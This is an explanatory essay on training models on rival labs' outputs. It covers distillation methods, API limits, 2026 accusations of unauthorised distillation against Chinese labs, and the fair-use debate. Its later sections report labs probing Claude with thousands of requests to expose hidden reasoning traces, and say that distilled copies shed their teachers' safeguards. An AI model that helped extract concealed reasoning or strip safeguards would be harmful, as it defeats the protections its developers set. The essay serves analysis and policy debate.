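# Training on and rating against rival AI models' outputs: how traits pass between labs, and what the rules can do

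## How one lab's model learns from another's

Distillation means training one AI model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs that build large language models use it mostly on their own models. A lab builds one large, expensive model, then trains smaller ones to reproduce as much of its behaviour as they can while costing less to run. But the teacher and student can also belong to different labs. A lab can pay for access to a competitor's model, collect its answers and train on them. Labs also test their models against competitors' models and use competitors' models to grade answers, and the results can end up in training too.

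The industry dispute is over unauthorised distillation, which means distilling a rival's model without the owner's permission, usually against the terms of service. Distillation itself is not contested. Even Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), in which the company accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models, describes the method as legitimate and routinely used by leading labs on their own models.

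A student acquires both task skill and traits from its teacher. A trait is a stable tendency beyond task skill, such as a model's style, the name it gives when a user asks what it is, a preference, a value, or a habit of refusing certain requests. A student may show a tendency that it didn't get from the teacher, so measuring the transfer of a trait takes some care. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, train two students by the same recipe, one on text from a teacher with the trait and one on text from a matched teacher without it. They then test both students for the trait and subtract the second score from the first, which removes the effects of the data format and the student's own starting point.

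### From compression to dispute

The name "distillation" comes from *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, who built on work by Rich Caruana and collaborators and thought of the method as compression. Averaging the predictions of many models is usually more accurate than relying on one, but it takes more computation. Hinton and colleagues trained a single speech-recognition model on the averaged predictions of ten, and it kept more than 80% of the gain in accuracy. In a test on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training images. After they corrected the student's general bias against answering "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned about 3s from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits, which reflect how much a particular 2 or 8 resembles a 3.

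By 2023, developers were using other companies' chatbots as teachers. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford trained LLaMA 7B, a small Meta model, on 52,000 demonstrations generated by OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The work cost under $600, and in a preliminary evaluation the result behaved much like the OpenAI model. The same year, LMSYS trained *Vicuna*, also based on LLaMA, on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted to a sharing site. In the title of its announcement, LMSYS claimed that Vicuna had 90% of ChatGPT's quality as judged by GPT-4, so OpenAI's models were used both to produce the training data and to rate the result.

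The dispute became front-page news in January 2025 with R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1 writes a step-by-step reasoning trace before its final answer, and it competed with OpenAI's o1 at what DeepSeek described as a fraction of the cost. Axios' *OpenAI says DeepSeek may have "inappropriately" used its models' output* (2025) reported that OpenAI was reviewing signs of distillation by DeepSeek, and noted that OpenAI's terms forbid using its outputs to develop competing models. David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, said there was "substantial evidence" of distillation. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reported that DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of their *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, could not be certain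 of this, but he thought replications by other labs showed that DeepSeek's method was good enough without such examples.

DeepSeek also distilled its own model, R1. It trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples that it had curated with R1, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). These smaller models were openly released ones from other labs, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama.

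### The routes into training

A rival's model can affect a lab's training in six ways, which differ in what the model contributes and how much access the lab needs.

| Route | What the rival's model contributes | What the lab needs |
|---|---|---|
| Copying answers | Finished text for the student to reproduce | Text |
| Matching probabilities | A probability for every possible next word | Probabilities over the whole vocabulary |
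| Scoring the student's answers | A probability for each word that the student wrote | Probabilities for text from another model |
| Judging | A grade, or a verdict between two answers | Text |
| Human comparison | An answer for people to set beside the lab's own | Text |
| Second-hand text | Answers that other people published or sold | No access at all |

### Copying answers

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. To distil from answers, a lab sends the teacher a large number of prompts, stores what comes back and trains the student to make those same answers more probable. For a prompt $x$ and a teacher's answer $y$, the loss (the quantity that training reduces) is

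$$L_{\text{answers}} = -\sum_{t} \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $p_S$ is the probability the student assigns to the token the teacher wrote at position $t$, given the prompt and the answer so far. The lower this probability, the more the token adds to the loss, and a token with probability near 1 adds almost nothing. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that a model wrote the examples. It requires only the text of the teacher's answers, though the lab can also include the teacher's reasoning trace where it is visible.

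### Matching probabilities

An answer records only the tokens that the teacher happened to draw. The probabilities behind it also show what else the teacher might have written, and how readily. To use them, the lab trains the student to bring its whole distribution close to the teacher's at each position. The usual measure of distance is the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p_T \,\|\, p_S) = \sum_{v} p_T(v)\,\log\frac{p_T(v)}{p_S(v)}$$

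For each token $v$ in the vocabulary, the sum takes the logarithm of the ratio of the teacher's probability to the student's and multiplies it by the teacher's probability. The result is zero when the two distributions agree and large when the student gives little probability to a token that the teacher often writes.

Suppose the text so far is "The results were", and only three words can follow. The teacher assigns probabilities of 0.7 to "clear", 0.2 to "mixed" and 0.1 to "striking", while the student assigns them 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The three terms of the sum are 0.39, −0.14 and −0.07, so the forward KL is about 0.18 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms).

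A model computes its probabilities from raw scores called logits, one per token. Hinton and colleagues showed that, at the ordinary setting, the slope of the loss with respect to each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. In the example, the slopes are −0.3 for "clear", +0.2 for "mixed" and +0.1 for "striking". Training moves each score against its slope, so the score for "clear" goes up and the other two go down. If one step moved the scores by exactly those amounts, the student's probabilities would become roughly 0.52, 0.31 and 0.17, and the divergence would fall from 0.18 to 0.07. In a real network, a training step changes the scores only indirectly, by changing the weights. The same weights produce the network's predictions for every other sentence, so correcting one word after "The results were" also shifts what the model writes elsewhere.

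Training on the teacher's answers aims at the same target as training on its probabilities, but with more noise. If the teacher writes "clear", the student's slopes for that example are −0.6, +0.4 and +0.2. The words "mixed" and "striking" give different slopes, but over many samples, in the proportions 70, 20 and 10, the average is again −0.3, +0.2 and +0.1. *On-Policy Distillation*, a technical post by the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes sampled text as an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) gives the algebra, showing that the average loss on the teacher's tokens equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, which the student cannot affect. A lab without access to probabilities can therefore make up much of the difference by collecting more answers. The equivalence assumes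 that the lab keeps every answer. If it discards the wrong or clumsy ones, as labs often do, the student approaches an edited version of the teacher.

### Scoring the student's own answers

Both methods described so far usually train the student on text that the teacher wrote. In use, the student continues its own text, including any mistakes, and may drift into situations that the teacher's answers never covered. Song and Zheng cite a worst-case result from robotics and control in which a small error rate $\epsilon$ in imitating an expert can produce a total error of order $\epsilon T^2$ over $T$ steps, because early errors lead to unfamiliar situations where further errors are likely.

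On-policy distillation deals with this by having the student write the answers, while the teacher only scores how likely it finds each word. The standard loss is the reverse KL divergence, averaged over positions in the student's own text:

$$D(p_S \,\|\, p_T) = \sum_{v} p_S(v)\,\log\frac{p_S(v)}{p_T(v)}$$

The teacher and student have swapped places, so the loss is now weighted by the student's probabilities and is high when the student often writes things the teacher seldom would. In practice, a lab can skip the sum and score only the token the student sampled. The score is the logarithm of the teacher's probability for that token minus the logarithm of the student's. After "The results were", the word "clear" would score +0.56, and "mixed" and "striking" would each score −0.69. Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. The average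 score, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is −0.19, which is the reverse KL with its sign changed.

Thinking Machines gives an example with a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student model treated it as pure arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher, a larger Qwen model that solves the problem, gave the worst scores to the tokens that began the misleading phrases. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer was entirely predictable from the preceding text.

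In the three-word example, the two divergences have almost the same slopes, about −0.30, +0.20 and +0.10. They differ when the student hardly ever writes what the teacher favours. If the student gave "clear" a probability of only 0.001 and split the rest two to one between the other words, the slope for "clear" would be −0.70 under forward KL but only about −0.008 under reverse KL. Reverse KL therefore mainly affects things the student already does some of the time. That is one reason why Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, start from students that can already write passable answers. Student-written text is usually paired with reverse KL, but it doesn't have to be. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning* (2026) treats the choice of who writes the text and the choice of divergence as separate, and Agarwal and colleagues tried several combinations.

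The method can be very efficient. With small models, Agarwal and colleagues found that it improved the student, on average, 1.7 to 2.1 times as much as the older methods did, depending on the task. Thinking Machines cites figures from the Qwen team, whose student reached 74.4% on a mathematics competition test after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct final answers, took 17,920 GPU hours to reach 67.6%. However, Qwen was distilling its own models, and that seems to matter. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report that on-policy distillation improves a student quickly, but that progress then stalls or even reverses, especially when teacher and student come from different model families (different base models or different developers' lines). They were promoting a replacement for the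 method, but their explanation is plausible: the more the two models differ, the noisier the teacher's word-by-word scores become as guidance.

### What an ordinary API returns

Labs sell access to their models through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send prompts and receive answers. The answers are always text, sometimes with a few probabilities. OpenAI's API reference, *Create chat completion*, describes an option to return log-probabilities for the tokens the model generates, with up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position, and warns that support varies among newer reasoning models. Google introduced a similar option for Gemini, also with a limit of 20, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented it as a tool for developers. A customer has since complained on Google's forum, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, that the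 newest models don't return log-probabilities. Anthropic offers a version of its API that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but its 2025 documentation lists that version's log-probability field as always empty.

Twenty alternatives are a tiny fraction of a vocabulary that commonly exceeds 100,000 tokens, but the bigger obstacle is which tokens are listed and whose text they apply to. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) describes training with only 16 tokens per position, but those were the student's likeliest tokens at positions in the student's text. The OpenAI and Google options report the teacher's likeliest tokens in the teacher's own answer. Hugging Face's *Distilling 100B models 40x faster with TRL* draws the same distinction between a shortened forward KL, which uses the teacher's top tokens, and a shortened reverse KL, which uses the student's. An API's list could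 thus support a rough version of probability matching on the teacher's answers, but it covers the wrong tokens and the wrong text for on-policy distillation. The standard methods also need a shared vocabulary, as *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) points out, and competing labs often divide text into tokens differently.

*SODA* (2026) therefore treats standard on-policy distillation as impossible through a text-only API, but researchers have found partial substitutes. In a typical setting, described in *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the teacher answers a prompt once, the student answers it several times, and the teacher's text is used to grade the student's attempts. Song and Zheng describe two ways to grade them. One trains another model to distinguish the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that this model classifies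 as the teacher's. The other creates a list of grading criteria from the differences between the teacher's and student's answers. Both methods score the student's whole answer and give no word-by-word guidance.

Anyone who downloads an openly released model can see all its probabilities, so these limits apply only to closed models. Unauthorised distillation of a closed model has to rely mostly on the text it produces.

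### Judges, comparisons and second-hand text

A rival's model can also shape a student by judging answers rather than writing them. A lab may use it as a judge model, which grades answers or picks the better of two. Each pick is a preference label, and the lab can use many labels or grades to train a reward model, whose scores then guide the student's training. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader in this way. A verdict conveys far less information than an answer, and less still than a full set of probabilities. Song and Zheng note that a judgment covers only the response being judged, while a distribution also rates the alternatives that the student did not choose. Many thousands of verdicts together still form a record of what the judge rewards.

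Human raters can fill the same role. A lab that wants to know whether its model beats a competitor's will show raters an answer from each and ask which they prefer. The competitor's model doesn't affect training if the lab uses these labels only to report a win rate. But if the lab trains on the labels, every time the raters chose the competitor's answer pushes the student towards whatever made that answer better, or at least more pleasing.

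A lab can train on a rival's outputs second-hand, without dealing with the rival. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek as stating that it trained R1's base model on plain web pages and e-books and did not deliberately use machine-written data. DeepSeek adds that some of those pages contained a significant number of answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model may have picked up knowledge from them indirectly. Most other models trained on the recent web are in the same position. Licensed data is harder to check. DeepSeek states that it licenses datasets from third parties under signed agreements, but it doesn't name them, and outsiders cannot find out whether a rival's model wrote any of the data.

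## The case for treating unauthorised distillation as theft and a security threat

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and the US government all describe large-scale unauthorised distillation as theft or something close to it, and most also say it endangers national security. In 2026 they began to publish which labs they suspected, how many answers those labs had collected, and what the labs had asked for. None of them is neutral, because the companies sell the models being distilled and the US government sees itself in a race with China over AI.

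### Why the accusers call it theft

According to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), anyone who wanted a technology company's trade secrets in the past usually had to break into its computers. When a company offers its model as a service, a competitor can instead become a customer and use the model's answers to reproduce part of what it does. Google calls this intellectual property theft, and in a shorter post about the same findings, Google (2026) called it "a type of corporate espionage".

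The complaint is largely about cost. In a memo to the House of Representatives' committee on China, dated 12 February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on what American labs had developed. According to Bloomberg's report on the memo, carried by Taipei Times (2026), American labs have spent billions of dollars on infrastructure and charge for their best services, while DeepSeek and many other Chinese developers charge no monthly subscription. If the cheap product owes its quality to the expensive one, the company that paid for the research may lose customers to the company that copied it.

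Anthropic puts more weight on how the labs get access. It does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so a Chinese lab cannot simply sign up. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines "illicit distillation" as a covert, industrial-scale campaign to replicate a model's capabilities without authorisation, and says that fraud typically makes it possible. By Anthropic's account, resellers open thousands of accounts under false identities, pay with stolen cards, and use access credentials stolen from real customers. If so, the cardholders and those customers are victims too, and the fraud is a separate wrong from the distillation, whatever the buyer uses the access for.

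### The national security argument

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and Anthropic argued in February 2026 that distillation undermines those controls. A lab short of chips will struggle to run the experiments needed to build a leading model, but it can train on the answers of another lab's model. If its next model is good, observers conclude that the controls have failed, although part of the progress came from American models. Anthropic adds that large-scale distillation also requires advanced chips, so it sees distillation as a reason to keep the controls. FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China's DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, also presents distillation as a way around the chip rules. The argument is coherent, but its strength depends on how much the labs gained from distillation, which is hard to measure. Anthropic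 also supported export controls before it made these accusations.

The US government has started to control access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's newest models because officials feared that military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy them. Anthropic responded by disabling those models worldwide, according to *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

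The other security argument concerns safeguards, the protections against misuse in and around a model. A student may acquire the teacher's skill without its refusals, and it does not come with the filters and account checks that the teacher's owner runs. In February Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" its safeguards; by September it said that they do not transfer. It also reported that, in its own research, a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects. OpenAI raised the same worry about biology and chemistry in its memo.

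The White House has adopted most of this case. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign actors, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that he was concerned that the copies appear to match American models at a fraction of the cost, and that copying can remove guardrails meant to keep answers politically neutral. But Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reported that Kratsios also said the copies do not reproduce the originals' full capabilities.

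### What the companies counted

OpenAI's memo, as reported, dealt with methods more than volumes. According to a Reuters report in The News, OpenAI said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had hidden the source of their requests through third-party services, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs for distillation. OpenAI said such activity came mostly from China and occasionally from Russia, and had continued despite efforts to remove the users responsible.

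Google published its threat report on the same day. The report described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that apparently tried to reproduce Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google said its systems had recognised the campaign as it happened. Google Threat Intelligence Group attributed distillation attempts to companies and researchers around the world, without naming a lab or singling out a country. In written testimony to the House committee that April, Yusuf Mahmood nevertheless listed Google among the companies that had accused Chinese firms.

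Anthropic has given by far the most detail. In February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot (which makes the Kimi models) and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Its September report covered seven Chinese labs.

| Lab | Exchanges, February disclosure | Exchanges, September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Not named | Over 151 million | May to July 2026 |
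| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Over 23 million | May to July 2026 |
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July 2026 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not named | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July 2026 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April 2026 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | No count | |
| SenseTime | Not named | No count | |

Anthropic attributed about 80 times as many exchanges to DeepSeek for two weeks in July as in its entire February disclosure. Anthropic strengthened its detection systems between the two reports, which may explain part of the increase. In a letter to two senators, Anthropic gave an earlier figure for Alibaba of 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That period overlaps with the one in the table, so the two figures shouldn't be added together.

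The counts are also a poor guide to how much training data the labs obtained. Anthropic uses "requests" and "exchanges" interchangeably for Xiaomi's 400,000, which suggests that it counts every request separately, and a coding agent may send dozens of requests during one task. Many exchanges also produced no answer to copy. Anthropic attributed to Zhipu more than 3 million exchanges over ten days in June, and in most of them Claude was cleaning up text that Zhipu had already collected. Still, even 1% of 151 million exchanges would exceed the roughly 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to distil R1.

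### What the labs asked for

In the February cases, the labs mostly wanted help with the tasks Claude was best known for. MiniMax concentrated on coding and using software tools. Moonshot wanted help with those too, along with data analysis, computer vision and developing agents that operate a computer. DeepSeek used Claude as a grader and also collected worked reasoning on many kinds of task.

Anthropic also caught DeepSeek asking for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects. If that is right, DeepSeek was using Claude to produce a trait that Claude does not have. A student's habits can therefore come from the instructions a lab gave the teacher, as well as from the teacher's own tendencies.

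By September, reasoning traces had become a central target. Anthropic normally hides Claude's full reasoning from customers, and several labs looked for ways to make the model write it out. One lab tested over 12,000 different requests. Most failed, and the lab then used the successful ones on a larger scale. According to Anthropic, Alibaba turned the reasoning it obtained into training data for its Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 models.

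Some labs used Claude for other purposes in training. Zhipu used it to judge answers, filter data and write tasks with solutions and tests. In one cybersecurity project, Zhipu collected answers from another American company's best model and used Claude mainly to grade them. It had first tried Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, but gave up because of Fable's safeguards. Alibaba used Claude to help build the infrastructure and practice environments for developing its own models. Anthropic reports all of this together with distillation, although help with software infrastructure would not by itself put Claude's text into a student model's training data.

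SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Applications and routing services had logged those conversations. A lab that buys such transcripts doesn't need accounts of its own, so the usual accusation of account fraud applies to its suppliers, if it applies to anyone.

The accusation against MiniMax is more speculative. Anthropic says that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reseller offering only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and that it did so to harvest users' conversations for training. The hidden ownership is suspicious. The choice of models is weaker evidence, because a reseller whose customers can already get Chinese models elsewhere would have a commercial reason to offer only American ones.

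### Customers' requests sent to Claude

Anthropic also reported that DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers believed they were using a DeepSeek or Kimi model, but Claude wrote the answers. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts. DeepSeek selected requests from people using its models through coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code. Anthropic says both companies saved exchanges to train their models.

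Xiaomi instead answered customers with its own MiMo models, recorded the sessions, and later replayed them through Claude. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model partly to gather these sessions, since most of the replaying began just as the trial was ending. Real sessions make good training prompts because they cover what customers want, including requests that a lab's staff might not think of.

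In one of the relayed requests, a user who Anthropic thinks was probably affiliated with the Chinese military had uploaded surveillance data about a person in Chengdu. Others contained working credentials for a Russian government database and the internal code of major Chinese companies. If Anthropic's account is accurate, DeepSeek and Moonshot sent Chinese users' secrets to an American company whose investigators could read them.

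That possibility has apparently worried the Chinese government. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that China's internet regulator was investigating both companies. An investigation does not confirm the allegation, but the regulator is much better placed than any foreign critic to obtain the companies' server records and check it.

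### How Anthropic identified the labs

In February Anthropic said it had attributed each campaign to a specific lab "with high confidence", using internet addresses, request metadata and the infrastructure behind the accounts. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms.

The evidence differed from lab to lab. The accounts linked to DeepSeek sent similar traffic at coordinated times and shared payment methods, and Anthropic used metadata to trace them to particular researchers. For Moonshot, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans. It detected the campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

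Some of this would be strong evidence if others could inspect it. Metadata that leads to a named employee is much harder to explain away than a surge of similar prompts. The accounts alone are less informative because several labs may use the same reseller. Anthropic found requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi in some of the accounts Alibaba used, so it had to sort the traffic by lab before counting each lab's share.

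Anthropic wrote that it was publishing its February findings "to make the evidence available to everyone with a stake in the outcome", but it published only counts and descriptions, not the underlying records. Its September report lists internet addresses and domain names for several other kinds of misuse, which lets other companies search their own logs for the same operators, but it gives no such list for the distillation cases. There are respectable reasons to withhold the records, which contain customers' data and would show the labs which of their habits had exposed them. Outsiders therefore have to take the attributions largely on trust. They can examine the accused labs' models for resemblances to Claude, but a resemblance alone does not show how many accounts a lab opened or which requests it sent.

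### The joint advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026, the US National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name abroad) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. All of these companies except StepFun also appear in Anthropic's second report, published two days later.

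The agencies describe distillation as "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. They infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns, but that evidence is not enough to establish it. DeepSeek reported training V3, the model on which it built R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Billions of tokens from American models would be a tiny share of that, although they could matter much more in the later stages of training, which use far less data. The agencies' better point is that DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million excludes the cost of acquiring data. DeepSeek's own technical report presents that figure as the cost of the official training run alone, excluding earlier research.

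The advisory's most specific claim about DeepSeek conflicts with the models' release dates. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of the twelve came out. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 in February 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 in May, Claude Opus 4.1 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, came out in July and GPT-5 in August. Of the twelve, GPT-4 and GPT-4o are old enough to have contributed to the original R1, and perhaps so is a model the agencies call "GPT-4 Mini".

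The agencies may have meant later versions. DeepSeek updated R1 in mid-2025 and released new versions of V3 until December, and some of those could have learned from GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. But neither of those models was available by mid-2025, so if the agencies meant later versions, they have the period wrong. Either way, the list is not a reliable record of what went into the original R1. The mistake does not clear DeepSeek, because the older suspicion that R1 learned from OpenAI's models doesn't depend on the list.

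Two entries for Moonshot also look doubtful. One of its alleged sources is gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download under a permissive licence, so training on its outputs would not normally be unauthorised. The agencies also write that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic's report mentions only one distillation case involving a model of Fable's class, and it attributes the attempt on Fable it describes to Zhipu. Perhaps Moonshot obtained Fable's answers second-hand.

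The advisory may not be independent confirmation of Anthropic's findings, because Anthropic shares technical indicators with the authorities and the agencies may be relying partly on its records. The two documents also sometimes cover different periods. The advisory dates Alibaba's distillation to late 2025, whereas Anthropic's count begins in May 2026. The agencies are cautious about Beijing's role, saying that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". As The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) points out, awareness is a weaker charge than direction.

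### The replies from China

The accused companies have mostly left the public argument to others. None of the six responded to requests for comment on the advisory, according to The Next Web. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about OpenAI's memo, and Alibaba did not immediately answer the agency's questions about Anthropic's letter. Alibaba also had not replied to the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, when the paper published its story. DeepSeek gave the referees of its *Nature* paper a more direct denial, but it concerned R1 and OpenAI's models, not the campaigns Anthropic says it observed in 2026.

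The Global Times story *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) relied on Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute on the AI industry. Tian called Anthropic's accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and said distillation was common throughout the industry. Less than three months later, Anthropic named SenseTime as one of the seven labs.

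The Chinese government answered the advisory within a day. Liu Chang, a spokesman for its embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning called them unfounded and credited China's progress to self-reliance and open cooperation, as China Daily's *China slams US allegations on AI distillation* (2026) reported.

China's commerce ministry gave the fullest response, in Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It called the accusations groundless and without legal basis, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies, but it did not address any particular account, model or date. It devoted more of the statement to defending distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use. It also accused Washington of trying to preserve a monopoly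 on computing power and data.

The ministry also accused the United States of double standards, saying that some American companies had disclosed distilling many Chinese models. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because many Chinese developers release their models under licences that permit distillation, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google forbid competitors to train on their closed models' outputs without permission.

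## The case for treating it as ordinary practice

American researchers, investors and technology writers also defend distillation as an ordinary technique, and some of them want the law to protect it. They argue that the big labs learned from other people's work, that nearly everyone distils, that the public gains from cheap open models, and that a crackdown would mainly help the companies asking for one. Few of them defend everything Anthropic says it observed. The dispute is mostly over whether training on a rival's answers is wrong even when no one used fraud, such as a stolen credit card, to get them.

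### Learning from other people's text

Labs train language models on enormous amounts of text whose authors never gave permission. In the United States they defend this as fair use, a copyright doctrine that allows some unlicensed copying. On 1 September 2026 the Justice Department took their side in the lawsuit brought by the New York Times and other publishers against OpenAI. In its brief, the department called OpenAI's training "exceedingly transformative" and warned that a duty to license everything would give foreign rivals with no such duty an advantage. A week later, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued their advisory against Chinese labs that had trained on American models' answers. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, argues that Washington cannot consistently defend the first kind of training and condemn the second.

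The charge of inconsistency has some force. If a model may learn from a newspaper article without the newspaper's permission, it is hard to see why learning from Claude's answers would be stealing from Anthropic. The newspaper at least owns the copyright in its article, whereas *Stealing the mind of a machine* (Karim, 2026) raises the possibility that nobody owns the text a model produces.

But the comparison supports a freedom to distil only for people who think the labs are right about fair use. A publisher suing OpenAI could accept the comparison and conclude that both kinds of training need permission. Mike Masnick, the founder of Techdirt, thinks the labs are right. He considers the Justice Department's legal analysis correct and warns that a ruling against fair use would also endanger search engines, book scanning and text mining for research. Willison (2026), in *Who's Afraid of Chinese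 Models?*, quotes the technology analyst Ben Thompson's proposal for a statute that would declare the collection of training data fair use and also bar terms of service that forbid distillation, at least for American companies. The labs would gain legal protection for the data they had already taken, and in return they could no longer stop American competitors from distilling their models.

The usual reply is that anyone who opens an account with Anthropic or OpenAI accepts terms that restrict the use of outputs to build competing models, while people who publish web pages have made no agreement with the labs. This answers the argument as a matter of law, because fair use is a defence against a copyright claim and does not release a customer from a contract. A lab can therefore consistently hold that it may train on public text and that its own customers must keep to their agreements.

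The reply is weaker as a moral argument, because authors who agreed to no terms also never agreed to have their work used for training. The labs can demand a promise because they control access to their models, while most people who published openly on the web had no practical way to demand one. Many websites have terms that forbid scraping, and a lab that ignores them has little standing to insist on its own. The reply also applies only to those who made the promise. By Anthropic's account, SenseTime bought transcripts of Claude conversations from data vendors, and a buyer without an account may never have accepted Anthropic's terms. Even when a company has accepted the terms, its consent can justify a complaint about breach of contract but doesn't make the breach theft.

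A better reason for treating the two cases differently is that a distilled chatbot may do the same job as its teacher model, for the same customers. A chatbot trained on newspapers is a different kind of product from a newspaper, though the publishers suing OpenAI would say that it still competes with them. The difference is one of degree, and it gives no reason to object when someone uses a rival's outputs to build a tool that the rival doesn't sell.

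The government can also be read as consistent, since both the brief and the advisory favour American AI companies over Chinese ones. But a policy of supporting national industry doesn't provide a general principle about who may learn from whose work.

### How common the practice is

The clearest admission by a large lab came in court. On 30 April 2026, while Elon Musk was testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's lawyer asked whether his AI company, xAI, had ever distilled OpenAI's technology. Musk replied that AI companies generally distil one another. When the lawyer asked whether that was a yes, he said "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*. TechRound, citing Reuters, reported that Musk later called it standard practice to use other AIs to validate one's own. His answers do not establish which of xAI's models learned from OpenAI's, or how much. xAI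 is also an alleged victim of distillation, since the joint advisory names its model Grok among those distilled.

Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, acknowledges in the same essay that the Olmo models, which he helped build at the non-profit research institute Ai2, are distilled from a mix of open and closed models. He thinks most start-ups and research groups with fewer resources than xAI have very likely distilled from Claude, GPT or Gemini to some degree. He also says the labs have mostly not enforced their rule against building competing models.

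Other common examples are less relevant. Lambert says that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are in large part distilled from Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* says that Western labs now use Chinese models as teachers, and cites Inkling, which Thinking Machines pre-trained independently before turning to synthetic data. If the teacher's licence permits distillation, its owner has no complaint. These cases show how widely labs distil across company and national borders, but not how many do so without permission. The evidence of unpermitted distillation is Musk's testimony, some of the Olmo training data, academic projects such as Stanford's Alpaca, and Lambert's estimate, which together are enough to show that Chinese labs are not the only ones doing it.

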